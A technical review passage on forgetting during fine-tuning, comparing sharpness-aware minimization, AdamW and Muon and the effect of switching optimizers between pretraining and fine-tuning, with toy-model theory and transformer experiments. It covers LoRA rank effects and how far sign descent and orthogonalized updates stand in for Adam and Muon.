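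Watts and colleagues pretrained models with 20 to 150 million parameters using either AdamW or sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). SAM computes the gradient after a small step that raises the loss, then uses it to update the original weights, so it favours weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly. When the two versions of a 60-million-parameter model reached the same loss on the new code dataset, fine-tuning had raised the pretraining loss by 0.5 after AdamW pretraining and by 0.1 after SAM pretraining. SAM also led to less forgetting when the models had the same pretraining loss, so slower learning doesn't explain its advantage.

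Larger peak learning rates and shorter decay periods also reduced forgetting, even when they made the pretrained model worse. A decay lasting 20 per cent of training gave the best pretrained model, while 5 per cent, the shortest decay tested, gave the best trade-off after fine-tuning. This supports a role for learning-rate decay more directly than the correlations do. But Watts and colleagues also found that AdamW models became more sensitive as pretraining grew from 12 to 192 billion tokens. Three researchers worked on both this paper and the original study of overtraining, so the two papers' results are not independent.

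At a larger scale, they took an OLMo-2-1B checkpoint trained on 4 trillion tokens and trained it on 50 billion more, with either the standard recipe or SAM. The SAM version scored slightly lower before fine-tuning (42.9 against 43.2 on average), but it forgot 31 per cent less after fine-tuning on MetaMath, a mathematics dataset, 22 per cent less with another mathematics dataset, and 35 per cent less with instruction following. It also lost 40 per cent less performance when its weights were rounded to 4 bits. The paper's conclusion reports no reduction in forgetting for a music dataset.

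The curvature formula only roughly predicts these results. When Watts and colleagues compared it with actual forgetting in the 60-million-parameter models, the formula usually overestimated the forgetting. The error grew with the number of pretraining tokens and the fine-tuning learning rate.

Changes to fine-tuning can also reduce the harm from overtraining. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) tested OLMo-1B checkpoints from different stages of pretraining and found that it helped to shift gradually from the pretraining loss to the fine-tuning loss, or to mix a fixed share of pretraining data into fine-tuning. The linear model suggests why mixing could work. For a learned feature, penalizing movement away from the pretrained weights is the same as adding $\lambda$ times the pretraining loss, so training on the old task as well keeps the feature between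 its old and new values.

*The Butterfly Effect* (2025) reports a related form of fragility, in which small disturbances during fine-tuning can send two runs to solutions separated by a region of high loss. Longer pretraining made small vision models more stable but could make MultiBERT and OLMo language models less stable. The experiments measured how far fine-tuning runs diverge and did not measure forgetting.

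### The penalty that pretraining leaves behind

In the model of Springer and colleagues, the fine-tuning data determine the whole target matrix. To study which solution fine-tuning reaches when the data leave a choice, we can return to underdetermined regression and give each input its own two-layer path:

$$f(x) = \sum_i u_iv_ix_i, \qquad \beta_i = u_iv_i.$$

This is a diagonal linear network. It computes the same functions as ordinary linear regression, with effective weights $\beta_i$, but gradient descent changes $\beta_i$ at a rate proportional to $u_i^2 + v_i^2$, so features with larger $u_i$ and $v_i$ adapt faster. When these weights start near zero, training tends towards the fit with the smallest $\ell_1$ norm, $\sum_i|\beta_i|$, which uses few features. For $x = (3,1)$ and $y = 4$, this fit is $(1.33, 0)$, whereas gradient descent on the one-layer model reaches $(1.2, 0.4)$.

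Anguita and colleagues pretrain such a network, keep its first layer and reset its last layer to a chosen size $g$. They use paired positive and negative paths, which they rebalance so that fine-tuning starts from the zero function. Pretraining can then affect fine-tuning only through the sizes of the first-layer weights. Among the solutions that fit the new data exactly, gradient descent with infinitesimal steps reaches the one that minimizes the sum of

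$$q_i(\beta_i) = \frac{k_i}{4}\Big(1 - \sqrt{1+h_i^2} + h_i\operatorname{arcsinh}h_i\Big), \qquad h_i = \frac{2\beta_i}{k_i}.$$

The number $k_i$ carries the memory of pretraining:

$$k_i = 2c(1+\delta)\Big(1 + \sqrt{1 + (\beta_i^{\text{pre}}/c)^2}\Big) + g^2.$$

Here $c$ measures the overall size of the weights at the start of pretraining. $\delta$ compares the sizes of the two layers at that time. It ranges from −1 to 1 and is positive when the first layer is larger. A larger pretrained weight $\beta_i^{\text{pre}}$ increases $k_i$, which lowers the penalty for using the feature again.

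For example, let $c = 0.001$, $\delta = 0$ and $g = 0$. The penalty for giving a feature a weight of 1 is 2.95 if the feature is new and 0.23 if it has $\beta_i^{\text{pre}} = 1$, so fine-tuning strongly favours the old feature. If $\delta = -0.99$, the penalties are 5.26 and 2.15, and their ratio falls from about 13 to about 2.4. The value of $\delta$ doesn't affect which function pretraining reaches, so two networks with identical pretrained predictions can differ in how readily they reuse old features.

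The extreme settings give simpler penalties.

| Setting | Penalty approaches, up to scale | Fit that fine-tuning favours |
|---|---|---|
| $\delta \to -1$, $g \to 0$ | $\sum_i \lvert\beta_i\rvert$ | Few features, whether old or new |
| $c \to 0$, $\delta \to 1$, $g = 0$ | $\sum_i \beta_i^2/\lvert\beta_i^{\text{pre}}\rvert$ | Old features, with no preference for using few |
| $c \to \infty$ or $g \to \infty$ | $\sum_i \beta_i^2$ | Small weights spread over many features |

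Intermediate settings favour both reuse and a small number of features, but Anguita and colleagues prove that the two preferences cannot both be at full strength. The best balance depends on the task. In one comparison, pretraining used 10 per cent of the features. When fine-tuning needed all of these features, a strong preference for reuse gave the lowest error. When it needed only a tenth of them, a lower $\delta$ was better, because the network had to discard most of what it had learned. The error formulas come from the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous, but they matched simulations.

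Anguita and colleagues also tested these predictions in ResNet-18. They pretrained it on 98 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, an image dataset, then fine-tuned it on the remaining two, and repeated this for fifty random splits. Starting with smaller weights in the earlier layers improved accuracy on the new classes, as the theory predicts for a lower $\delta$, although the order of the individual settings was not always consistent. Larger weights throughout the network reduced accuracy. The experiment supports the claim that the size of each layer's initial weights affects fine-tuning, but it measured how well the network learned the new classes, not how much it forgot the old ones.

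### Starting from the pretrained function

Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't reset the function to zero. Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks*, keep the pretrained weights $\beta^0$ and let the difference between the sizes of the two layers shrink to zero. In this limit, the main part of the penalty is

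$$R(\beta) = \sum_{i\,\text{new}}|\beta_i| + \sum_{i\,\text{old}}\big(|\beta_i| - \operatorname{sign}(\beta_i^0)\beta_i\big).$$

The penalty for a new feature is $|\beta_i|$. For an old feature, the penalty is zero if the coefficient keeps its sign and $2|\beta_i|$ if the sign reverses. The penalty doesn't depend on the size of the pretrained coefficient.

Suppose pretraining on $x = (1,0)$, $y = 1$ has left the weights at $(1,0)$, and the fine-tuning example is $z = (1,3)$, $b = 6$. From a tiny start, the diagonal network would learn $(0,2)$. From the pretrained weights, it reaches $(6,0)$, which carries no penalty. One-layer gradient descent from $(1,0)$ would reach $(1.5, 1.5)$. The diagonal network reuses the old feature but multiplies its weight by 6, so the damage to the old task is 12.5, compared with 0.125 for the one-layer model. A preference for reuse can therefore increase forgetting.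 If the new target is −6 instead, the diagonal network sets the old feature's weight to zero and learns $(0,-2)$, because reversing the old sign would carry a larger penalty.

Reuse does reduce the amount of data needed to learn the new task. Suppose the correct solution uses $s$ of $d$ possible features. Let $m$ count the relevant features that pretraining missed or gave the wrong sign, and let $f_0$ count the irrelevant features it left active. Without noise, Declèves and colleagues prove that a number of examples of order

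$$s + f_0 + m\log d$$

is enough to recover the correct weights. With $d = 10{,}000$, $s = 100$ and $f_0 = 0$, this expression is about 1,020 when pretraining supplies no features and about 190 when only ten are missing, ignoring constants.

When the targets are noisy, an exact fit is undesirable, so the path of training matters more than the penalty on the final solution. In the limit that Declèves and colleagues study, new features become active one after another. With enough examples and a strong enough signal, the network recovers all the relevant features before it activates any new irrelevant one. A relevant feature that has the wrong sign after pretraining takes longer, because the network must first turn it off and then learn it with the opposite sign. Their stopping rule ends fine-tuning when the gradient for the next new feature is small enough to be due to noise. This rule cannot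 reliably remove irrelevant features inherited from pretraining, because these incur no penalty while they keep their signs.

Both analyses use infinitesimal steps, but Rofin and colleagues show that step size matters in diagonal networks too. They fine-tuned a network with 100 features on a task that shared only some of its features with pretraining, using small random batches and two different step sizes. Training loss came close to zero with both step sizes, but the larger steps erased more of the old features that the new task did not need. They found the same pattern in four language models with about a billion parameters each, where fine-tuning with higher learning rates led to lower scores on six tests of general ability at the same training loss on the instruction data.

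## What trained transformers show about switching optimizers

*Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Jingyuan Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave the first account of optimizer mismatch. It introduced Moonlight, a language model pretrained with Muon on 5.7 trillion tokens. Later papers describe the paper's fine-tuning results differently. According to Qu and colleagues, fine-tuning did worse with a different optimizer from the one used in pretraining, in either direction. According to *MuonAll* (2025), which presents a Muon variant for fine-tuning, Muon performed about as well as AdamW on a publicly available pretrained model. Both descriptions can be accurate if the penalty varies between models and tasks, as it did in later experiments.

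A test of mismatch needs a model pretrained with each optimizer, and each model must be fine-tuned with both. If Muon does worse than Adam on the Adam-pretrained model, Muon may just be worse for fine-tuning. Mismatch is the better explanation if Muon's disadvantage shrinks or reverses on the Muon-pretrained model.

### Two pretrained models and two optimizers

Qu and colleagues ran this test with NanoChat, an open-source recipe for small language models. They pretrained two models with 561 million parameters on about 11 billion tokens of educational web text, one with Muon and one with Adam. They tuned Adam's learning rate to bring the two models close on CORE, a combined benchmark score. The Muon model scored 0.21 and the Adam model 0.19. They then fine-tuned each model on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles, with both optimizers, using both full fine-tuning and rank-8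 LoRA. For every combination, they tried learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.9 and kept the best result.

The table gives the perplexity after fine-tuning, averaged over three random seeds. The numbers in brackets divide it by the model's perplexity before fine-tuning.

| Fine-tuning | Muon-pretrained | Adam-pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| Full, Muon | 14.38 (0.716) | 15.13 (0.719) |
| Full, Adam | 14.84 (0.739) | 14.95 (0.710) |
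| LoRA, Muon | 14.44 (0.719) | 15.23 (0.723) |
| LoRA, Adam | 14.72 (0.733) | 15.18 (0.721) |

After full fine-tuning, perplexity on the Muon-pretrained model was 3.2 per cent higher with Adam than with Muon, while on the Adam-pretrained model it was 1.2 per cent higher with Muon than with Adam. A general weakness of either optimizer cannot explain both results. The differences are small, though, and the tables do not include the spread across seeds.

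The learning-rate sweeps show a similar reversal. Adam's best learning rate was 0.03 on the Adam-pretrained model and 0.009 on the Muon-pretrained one. Muon's was 0.9 on the Muon-pretrained model and 0.5 on the Adam-pretrained one. Each optimizer needed smaller steps on the model that the other had pretrained, whereas both should have needed smaller steps on the same model if that model were simply more fragile. Qu and colleagues conclude that mismatch makes a model more sensitive to the strength of the updates. Since 0.9 was the highest rate they tried, Muon might have done better on the Muon-pretrained model with a higher one.

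Qu and colleagues report that LoRA shrinks the gap between the optimizers by 39 per cent on the Muon-pretrained model and by 78 per cent on the Adam-pretrained one. (The second figure comes from rounded ratios, and the perplexities in the table give 72 per cent.) But the mismatched optimizer improved in only one of these cases. On the Muon-pretrained model, LoRA lowered Adam's perplexity from 14.84 to 14.72. On the Adam-pretrained model, LoRA made both optimizers worse, and the gap shrank because Adam's perplexity rose by 0.23 and Muon's by only 0.10.

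Pretraining with Muon also produced weight matrices with a higher stable rank than pretraining with AdamW. In the NanoChat models, this difference was present throughout pretraining, both in the attention layers and in the other large layers. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (Liu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) reports the same difference in a model the size of GPT-2-small (about 123 million parameters), where the average stable rank over all linear layers was 115 after Muon and 66 after AdamW. These measurements show that the weights differ in structure, but not that this difference causes the mismatch.

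### Llama 2, T5 and CLIP

The larger experiments of Qu and colleagues use public models. Llama 2-7B is a language model with 7 billion parameters, T5-Base is an older text model, and CLIP ViT-B/32 matches images with text. Llama 2 and CLIP were pretrained with Adam, and T5 with Adafactor, a memory-saving relative of Adam. The scores below are percentages of correct answers, averaged over three seeds. The LoRA runs use rank 8. The tests for Llama 2 are GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, and HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks.

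| Model and test | Full, Adam | Full, Muon | LoRA, Adam | LoRA, Muon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B, mathematics | 61.66 | 57.37 | 59.64 | 59.57 |
| Llama 2-7B, code | 35.57 | 34.35 | 27.85 | 29.47 |
| Llama 2-7B, commonsense | 67.52 | 67.57 | 67.37 | 67.40 |
| T5-Base, five language tasks | 89.14 | 88.77 | 88.93 | 88.97 |
| CLIP, six image tasks | 86.55 | 86.05 | 84.17 | 84.48 |

Muon had a large penalty only on mathematics. The gap there, 4.3 points, is far bigger than the variation between seeds (a standard deviation of 0.8 for Muon and 0.04 for Adam). The code gap of 1.2 points is smaller than Adam's standard deviation of 1.4. Muon had no penalty on commonsense questions, and it beat Adam by 1.4 points on one of the six image tasks, recognizing car models. Qu and colleagues leave open why the severity varies so much between tasks.

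Under LoRA, the mathematics gap fell to 0.07 points. About half of this change came from Muon's improvement of 2.2 points and the rest from Adam's loss of 2.0. On the code and image tests, LoRA lowered both optimizers' scores, and Muon scored higher than Adam because it lost less. Pooling all 14 tasks, Qu and colleagues estimate that LoRA reduced Adam's advantage by 0.72 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.41 to 1.04. This is good evidence that LoRA brings the two optimizers' scores closer, but not that it generally improves Muon's.

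None of these public models has a Muon-pretrained counterpart in the study, so Muon might have done poorly in mathematics because it is weak at this kind of fine-tuning. Qu and colleagues tested only one Muon-pretrained model, the 561-million-parameter NanoChat. They also fine-tuned Llama 2-13B on code, where LoRA scored 34.8 with Muon and 33.2 with Adam. Full fine-tuning did not fit in memory with their setup, so the experiment can't show whether LoRA reduces the gap between the two optimizers.

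### Rank and forgetting

If LoRA helps by restricting the update, its benefit should fade as the rank grows. The rank-dependent bounds on the inflation factor also suggest this. Qu and colleagues tested ranks from 2 to 512 and tuned the learning rate separately for each. When they fine-tuned Llama 2-7B on mathematics, Muon matched or beat Adam at low and moderate ranks. At high ranks, Muon's accuracy fell while Adam's kept rising.

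The other two rank studies did not show this pattern. On code, the optimizers performed about equally at every rank. On the car images, Muon was better at nearly all ranks from 4 upwards, and its lead grew with rank. Qu and colleagues attribute the difference to milder mismatch on these two tasks. This explanation fits the full fine-tuning results, but the evidence for the predicted decline comes from only one model and one dataset.

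To measure forgetting, the Llama 2 models trained on mathematics were tested on five commonsense benchmarks. WinoGrande and BoolQ were left out because fine-tuning had improved the scores on them. Polar Express, which appears in two rows of the table, replaces Muon's Newton–Schulz coefficients with ones that orthogonalize more accurately.

| Method | Mathematics | Commonsense afterwards |
|---|---|---|
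| No fine-tuning | – | 63.5 |
| Full, Adam | 61.7 | 56.8 |
| Full, Muon | 57.4 | 55.4 |
| Full, Muon with Polar Express | 57.9 | 54.1 |
| LoRA, Adam | 59.6 | 57.7 |
| LoRA, Muon | 59.6 | 56.9 |
| LoRA, Muon with Polar Express | 59.2 | 56.4 |

With full fine-tuning, the model tuned with Muon learned less mathematics and forgot more than the one tuned with Adam. Qu and colleagues infer that optimizer mismatch actively disrupts pretrained knowledge, because a model that learns less would ordinarily be expected to forget less too. LoRA reduced Muon's forgetting, but at equal accuracy in mathematics, the model tuned with Muon still scored 0.8 points lower on commonsense than the one tuned with Adam. More accurate orthogonalization increased forgetting with both full fine-tuning and LoRA.

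The hypothesis does not fully explain how forgetting varied with rank. With a fixed learning rate, forgetting under Adam increased steadily as the rank rose. Under Muon, it fell at first, until it nearly matched Adam's level at ranks 32 to 64. At higher ranks, forgetting was rapid under both optimizers and faster under Muon. Qu and colleagues suggest that a very low rank leaves too little room to learn the task without disturbing what the model already knows. Restricting the rank therefore does not always limit the disruption.

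### How far the weights moved

Qu and colleagues also measured how far fine-tuning moved the weights of Llama 2-7B. In full fine-tuning on mathematics and code, Muon moved them about 2.4 times as far as Adam did in Euclidean distance. Muon moved them less than Adam did on the commonsense task, where there was no penalty, and on every task under LoRA. They see this correlation as support for the idea that LoRA protects the pretrained structure.

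Differences in learning rate could explain much of the pattern more simply. The version of Muon in these experiments rescales its steps so that their entries are typically about as large as Adam's. A higher learning rate should then move the weights further, whether or not the optimizer matches the model. The table compares the distances with the tuned learning rates.

| Fine-tuning | Muon's learning rate ÷ Adam's | Muon's distance ÷ Adam's |
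|---|---|---|
| Full, mathematics | 5 | 2.37 |
| Full, code | 5 | 2.44 |
| Full, commonsense | 2.5 | 0.80 |
| LoRA, mathematics | 1 | 0.83 |
| LoRA, code | 1 | 0.79 |
| LoRA, commonsense | 0.5 | 0.38 |

Muon moved the weights further than Adam only where tuning had selected a learning rate five times as high as Adam's. Under LoRA, halving the ratio of the learning rates roughly halved the ratio of the distances the weights moved. These distances are therefore not independent evidence that a mismatched optimizer pushes the weights further. They may still help explain the forgetting, because a larger change can do more damage.

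Qu and colleagues also report cosine distance, which measures the change in the direction of the weights. In full fine-tuning on mathematics and code, Muon's cosine distance was 5.6 to 7.4 times Adam's. These ratios are larger than the Euclidean ones, as expected for small changes, where cosine distance grows with the square of Euclidean distance. Each reported ratio is close to the square of the corresponding Euclidean ratio. For instance, $2.37^2$ is 5.62, and the reported ratio is 5.61.

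### Comparing whole trade-offs

Comparing methods by a single tuned run each can mislead, because a model trained with a higher learning rate usually learns more of the new task and forgets more of the old one. Liu and colleagues therefore pooled each method's checkpoints from all learning rates and compared the methods' frontiers, which are the checkpoints that no other checkpoint in the pool beat on both learning and forgetting. One method is better than another if its frontier has less forgetting at the same level of learning.

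In one paper, two GPT-2 models were pretrained on 8 billion tokens of web text, one with AdamW and one with Muon. Each was then fine-tuned on mathematics (MetaMathQA), instruction following (Alpaca) and code (Magicoder), with learning and forgetting measured by the loss on held-out text. In all six combinations of model and task, fine-tuning with the optimizer used in pretraining gave a better tradeoff between learning and forgetting than switching to the other. The paper's term for this is optimizer-model consistency. Models fine-tuned with plain gradient descent with momentum also learned the new tasks reasonably well, but they forgot much more at the same level of learning.

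In full fine-tuning of Llama 2-7B, AdamW gave a better frontier for mathematics than Muon did. This agrees with Qu and colleagues' result and shows that the gap did not come from using a single learning rate. But Liu and colleagues had no Muon-pretrained model of suitable size to compare with Llama 2-7B.

The two papers appear to disagree about LoRA. Qu and colleagues recommend it as a way to reduce mismatch, while Liu and colleagues found that for every LoRA checkpoint on GPT-2, some checkpoint from full fine-tuning with the pretraining optimizer was better on both measures. Higher LoRA ranks generally came closer to full fine-tuning. At the learning rate that produced the most learning, LoRA did forget less, as earlier work had reported, but full fine-tuning could forget as little with a lower learning rate.

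Qu and colleagues ask whether LoRA brings a mismatched optimizer closer to a matched one. Liu and colleagues do not test this in their main LoRA comparison on GPT-2, because they use the pretraining optimizer throughout. Their result does call into question the use of forgetting at one tuned learning rate as evidence for LoRA. In the forgetting table above, LoRA with Adam kept 0.9 points more commonsense accuracy than full fine-tuning but gained 2.1 points less in mathematics. Full fine-tuning at a lower learning rate might have kept as much commonsense accuracy while giving up less in mathematics.

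### An explanation based on activations

Liu and colleagues explain the effect through activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. They approximate the forgetting that a weight change $\Delta W$ causes in a layer by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,\|\Delta W x\|_2^2,$$

where $x$ is the layer's input when the network reads pretraining text. This has the same form as old-task damage in linear regression, but inside a network $x$ comes from earlier layers, so pretraining affects it.

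As with the max-norm budget, a sign-based step of size $\eta$ can change an output by as much as $\eta\|x\|_1$. Suppose a layer has 4,096 inputs and $x$ has Euclidean length 1. Then $\|x\|_1$ is 1 if only one input is nonzero and 64 if all inputs are equally large, so the same step can change the output 64 times as much in the second case. A Muon step with a given spectral norm has the same maximum effect in both cases. Adam should therefore be relatively safe in networks with sparse activations, where a few entries are much larger than the rest.

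AdamW-pretrained networks had sparser activations than Muon-pretrained ones, especially at the inputs of layers. Liu and colleagues measured this with $\|x\|_1/(\sqrt{d}\,\|x\|_2)$, the square root of the density measure that *signSGD* applied to gradients. They also trained networks with two optimizers derived from other norms, and the sparsity again matched what the norm would predict. They argue that an optimizer that limits a given norm of the weights also puts indirect pressure on the matching norm of the activations.

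From this they prove that fine-tuning with the same family of optimizer gives the least forgetting for a given amount of learning, up to a constant factor. The proof assumes that the forgetting formula holds, that the new task's loss falls in proportion to the weight change, and that the pretraining optimizer determines how the different norms of the activations compare. They concede that the last assumption may be somewhat strong. The experiments confirm that sparsity differs, but none of them changes a network's sparsity while holding its optimizer fixed, so the causal role of sparsity is still a hypothesis.

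Liu and colleagues also found a weakness of Muon that does not depend on mismatch. When they used the same optimizer for both stages, Muon had a clearly better frontier than AdamW on instruction following and a slightly better one on code. Its frontier on mathematics was slightly worse, even though Muon had lower loss on all three tasks before fine-tuning. They suspected that Muon memorizes examples before learning the patterns in them.

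To test this, they trained GPT-2 models on 40 million tokens, with the word order scrambled in about half of the text blocks. A model can reproduce scrambled text only by memorizing it. Given 128 tokens from the training data, the Muon-trained model reproduced the next eight exactly in 12.2 per cent of scrambled cases and 44.8 per cent of unscrambled ones. For the AdamW-trained model, the figures were 7.0 and 49.8 per cent. The result fits their suspicion, but these models were trained from scratch on a small corpus, not fine-tuned on mathematics.

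### More pretraining data reverses the ranking

Li and colleagues ask which pretraining optimizer produces the better model to fine-tune. This question differs from that of optimizer mismatch because they fine-tune each model with whichever optimizer suits it. They used AdamW or Muon to pretrain models with 30 to 600 million parameters on 150 million to 154 billion tokens, then fine-tuned them on two mathematics datasets, an instruction-following dataset and a music dataset. The study included nearly 600 pretraining runs and 29,000 fine-tuning runs.

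They compared frontiers of learning and forgetting, as Liu and colleagues did, and measured the amount of pretraining in tokens per parameter. For each model size and dataset, the table gives the smallest ratio at which the AdamW-pretrained model had the better frontier. A common estimate of the most efficient ratio for pretraining is 20 tokens per parameter.

| Parameters | Alpaca | GSM8K | MusicPile | StackMathQA |
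|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 160 | 80 | 640 | 320 |
| 60 million | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 100 million | 80 | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| 300 million | 40 | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| 600 million | 20 | 5 | 10 | 10 |

Muon-pretrained models did better than AdamW-pretrained models, or about as well, with little pretraining data, but did worse with a lot. The crossover came earlier in larger models. Muon reached the lower pretraining loss at every size and budget, so a developer choosing by that loss would always have picked Muon.

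These base models were the ones with the lowest pretraining loss, but Li and colleagues found the same reversal when they chose the pretraining learning rate for the best result after fine-tuning. They also tried two ways of limiting forgetting in the 60-million-parameter models. Replay mixed 10 to 30 per cent of pretraining data into fine-tuning, and elastic weight consolidation penalized changes to weights that matter for the old data. Both reduced forgetting and could delay the crossover, in some cases from 80 to 320 tokens per parameter. AdamW still did better at large budgets, except on StackMathQA at the largest budget with elastic weight consolidation.

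Two trends appear to drive the earlier crossover in larger models. At 40 tokens per parameter, Muon's advantage in pretraining loss shrank as the models grew. Muon-pretrained models also forgot more than AdamW-pretrained ones for the same amount of learning, and this gap widened with model size.

Li and colleagues also compared AdamW and Muon for fine-tuning 60-million-parameter models on GSM8K. On AdamW-pretrained models, AdamW gave a better frontier than Muon at every budget. On Muon-pretrained models, the two gave nearly the same frontier. At 19.2 billion tokens and above, the AdamW-pretrained model was better than the Muon-pretrained one with either fine-tuning optimizer, so matching the fine-tuning optimizer to the pretraining one did not make up for the difference between the pretrained models.

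### Robustness without a second optimizer

Li and colleagues also tested fragility with Gaussian noise instead of fine-tuning, as Springer and colleagues had. They scaled the noise to the size of each weight matrix and measured the rise in pretraining loss for 36 combinations of model size and data budget. In all 36, the loss rose more in the Muon-pretrained model than in the AdamW-pretrained one at every noise level between 0.5 and 20 per cent of the matrix norm. AdamW-pretrained models tolerated about 1.4 times as much noise for the same rise in loss. This difference grew with the pretraining budget, which connects it to the catastrophic overtraining described earlier.

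Despite this fragility, a Muon-pretrained model can still have lower loss than an AdamW-pretrained one after the same noise if the pretraining budget is small, because its loss was lower before the noise. As pretraining continues, this initial advantage shrinks and the extra damage from noise grows, so the AdamW model ends up with the lower loss. With strong enough noise, this crossover comes earlier in larger models, as it does after fine-tuning.

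To explain the fragility, Li and colleagues look at the scores (logits) that a model gives to possible next tokens. Their margin-to-spread ratio is

$$\text{MSR} = \frac{\text{correct score} - \text{average incorrect score}}{\text{standard deviation of the incorrect scores}}.$$

If the correct token has a score of 12 and the incorrect ones average 2 with a standard deviation of 2.5, the ratio of the gap to the spread is 4. When this ratio is high, a disturbance has to be large relative to the spread before many incorrect tokens overtake the correct one. Across 72 pretrained models, the ratio had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the amount of noise a model could tolerate. The ratio was higher for Muon at small data budgets and higher for AdamW at large ones.

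They derive the same trend in a linear associative memory, in which one $d \times d$ matrix stores $N$ random key-value pairs. After one step from zero, gradient descent's ratio divided by Muon's grows with $N/d$ once that budget is large enough, and approaches $3\pi/8 \approx 1.18$. In simulations with $d = 512$, gradient descent overtakes Muon when $N/d$ reaches about 5. After 10,000 steps, it also overtakes Muon as the budget grows.

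The match with language models is incomplete in two respects. In the theorem, gradient descent takes the place of AdamW. When Li and colleagues replaced it with the first AdamW step, which is essentially a SignGD step, its ratio rose towards Muon's but was still only 0.93 times as large at the biggest budget they tried. The effect of size also goes the other way. After long training, the crossover in the linear memory moved from about 4 facts per dimension at $d = 64$ to 9.9 at $d = 512$, while in language models it came at smaller budgets as size increased. (Facts per dimension and tokens per parameter are different measures, so the comparison is loose.)

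### Where the studies agree and conflict

Qu et al., Liu et al. and Li et al. all find that Adam or AdamW usually fine-tunes an Adam-pretrained model better than Muon does. Muon's disadvantage depends on the task and can disappear, as it does on the commonsense task with Llama 2 and in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*.

Results differ on whether Muon or Adam is better for fine-tuning Muon-pretrained models. Muon was better in experiments by Qu and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues, while neither optimizer was consistently better in those by Li and colleagues. *Muon$^p$* reports that Adam was better.

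These results are easier to reconcile if we separate two effects. Let $g$ be Adam's general advantage over Muon on a fine-tuning task and $m$ the benefit of matching the pretraining optimizer. Adam's lead is then $g + m$ on an Adam-pretrained model and $g - m$ on a Muon-pretrained one. In the NanoChat experiment, the leads are 0.009 and −0.023 in relative perplexity, so $g = -0.007$ and $m = 0.016$. Muon is slightly better in general in that experiment, but matching has a larger effect. If $g$ and $m$ are about equal, neither optimizer wins on Muon-pretrained models, as Li and colleagues found. If $g$ is larger than $m$, Adam wins on both, as in *Muon$^p$*. All these results are therefore compatible with a benefit from matching, even though the matched optimizer does not always win.

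The findings about pretraining optimizers are also more consistent than they first appear. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Ruan and colleagues in which Muon-pretrained models did better after fine-tuning, but note that the paper used little data. Liu and colleagues trained their GPT-2 models on about 65 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, the crossover table for 100-million-parameter models shows Muon ahead on Alpaca and AdamW ahead on both mathematics datasets. Liu and colleagues found the same split between instruction following and mathematics when they used the same optimizer, Muon or AdamW, for both pretraining and fine-tuning. The two studies used different pretraining text and partly different tasks, so the agreement is only suggestive.

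The noise experiments give a reason to treat fragility and mismatch as separate problems. Muon-pretrained models were more fragile even under noise that did not come from an optimizer, and matching the optimizer did not remove their disadvantage at large budgets. It is uncertain how either effect behaves at the scale of current models. The Muon-pretrained models in these three studies have at most 600 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of Kimi K2.

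## The argument from the toy model to transformers, premise by premise

The linear calculations and the transformer experiments agree in places. In both, the two optimizers reach different weights, and switching between them can do harm. To conclude that the calculations explain the harm in transformers, we need four premises:

1. SignGD and idealized Muon behave enough like Adam and Muon to stand in for them.
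2. The weights that an optimizer reaches from zero on one example resemble the weights it leaves after pretraining a transformer.
3. The size of the weight change, in the pretraining optimizer's native norm, determines how much fine-tuning harms the pretrained model.
4. LoRA reduces the harm because a low rank keeps the inflation factor small.

Qu and colleagues claim less than this. They say their propositions formalize the mechanism "in this simplified setting", and concede that, for the disruption of pretrained knowledge, "a theoretical characterization remains open".

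### Sign descent as a stand-in for Adam

Most tests of this stand-in compare training loss. *Deconstructing What Makes a Good Optimizer for Language Models* (2024) found that Signum (sign descent with momentum) was about as good and as stable as Adam in language modeling. The explanation starts from the case $\beta_1 = \beta_2$, in which both of Adam's averages weight past gradients in the same way. Adam's step for a weight with gradients $g$ is then Signum's step multiplied by

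$$\frac{|\operatorname{mean}(g)|}{\sqrt{\operatorname{mean}(g^2)}}.$$

This factor is 0.89 if the gradients have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and 0.32 if the standard deviation is 3. Adam therefore takes shorter steps for weights with noisy gradients, while Signum moves every weight equally far. Language models commonly use $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.95$, which the paper considers close to equal.

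*In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce* (Orvieto and Gower, 2025) reports a less favourable result. Orvieto and Gower trained 265 language models with 160 million parameters on 3.2 billion tokens, tuning the learning rate and momentum settings for each method. Signum closed most of the gap between plain stochastic gradient descent and Adam, but most of the 200 Adam runs still beat the best Signum run. They recommend equal averages for Adam, but this version of Adam is still not equivalent to Signum, since they reproduce the gap between the two on a quadratic loss with only nine dimensions.

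Training loss is also only indirect evidence, because two optimizers can reach the same loss with different weights. Liu and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They pretrained small networks with SignSGD (SignGD on random batches), AdamW and Muon, and SignSGD produced sparse input activations, as AdamW did. If Adam is safe for fine-tuning because it produces sparse activations, as they argue, then sign descent reproduces the relevant property of Adam.

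SignGD is a weaker stand-in for Adam in fine-tuning. Qu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2-7B with $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$, which are far from equal. One pass through 100,000 mathematics examples in batches of 32 takes 3,125 steps, so Adam's running average of squared gradients covers roughly the last third of the run, while SignGD uses only the current gradient.

Theory also limits how closely Adam resembles SignGD. SignGD moves each weight by the full learning rate at every step. For the networks that Gronich and Vardi study, Adam does nearly the same late in training only if the learning rate shrinks quickly. With a constant learning rate and three layers, Adam's step relative to the learning rate shrinks at least as fast as $t^{-2/3}$, so a thousandfold increase in training time makes it about a hundred times smaller or more. They warn that "transferring conclusions from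 sign descent to Adam requires careful justification". Their example is a recent argument that Adam's max-norm bias would make it hard for attackers to reconstruct training data from a network trained with Adam. That bias can be absent at a constant learning rate, so whether reconstruction would be hard is again an open question.

Exact orthogonalization seems a reasonable stand-in for Newton–Schulz. When Qu and colleagues replaced Newton–Schulz with the more accurate Polar Express, Muon's scores after full fine-tuning of Llama 2-7B rose by less than a point on mathematics and code. The gain is small compared with Muon's deficit on mathematics, although forgetting also increased.

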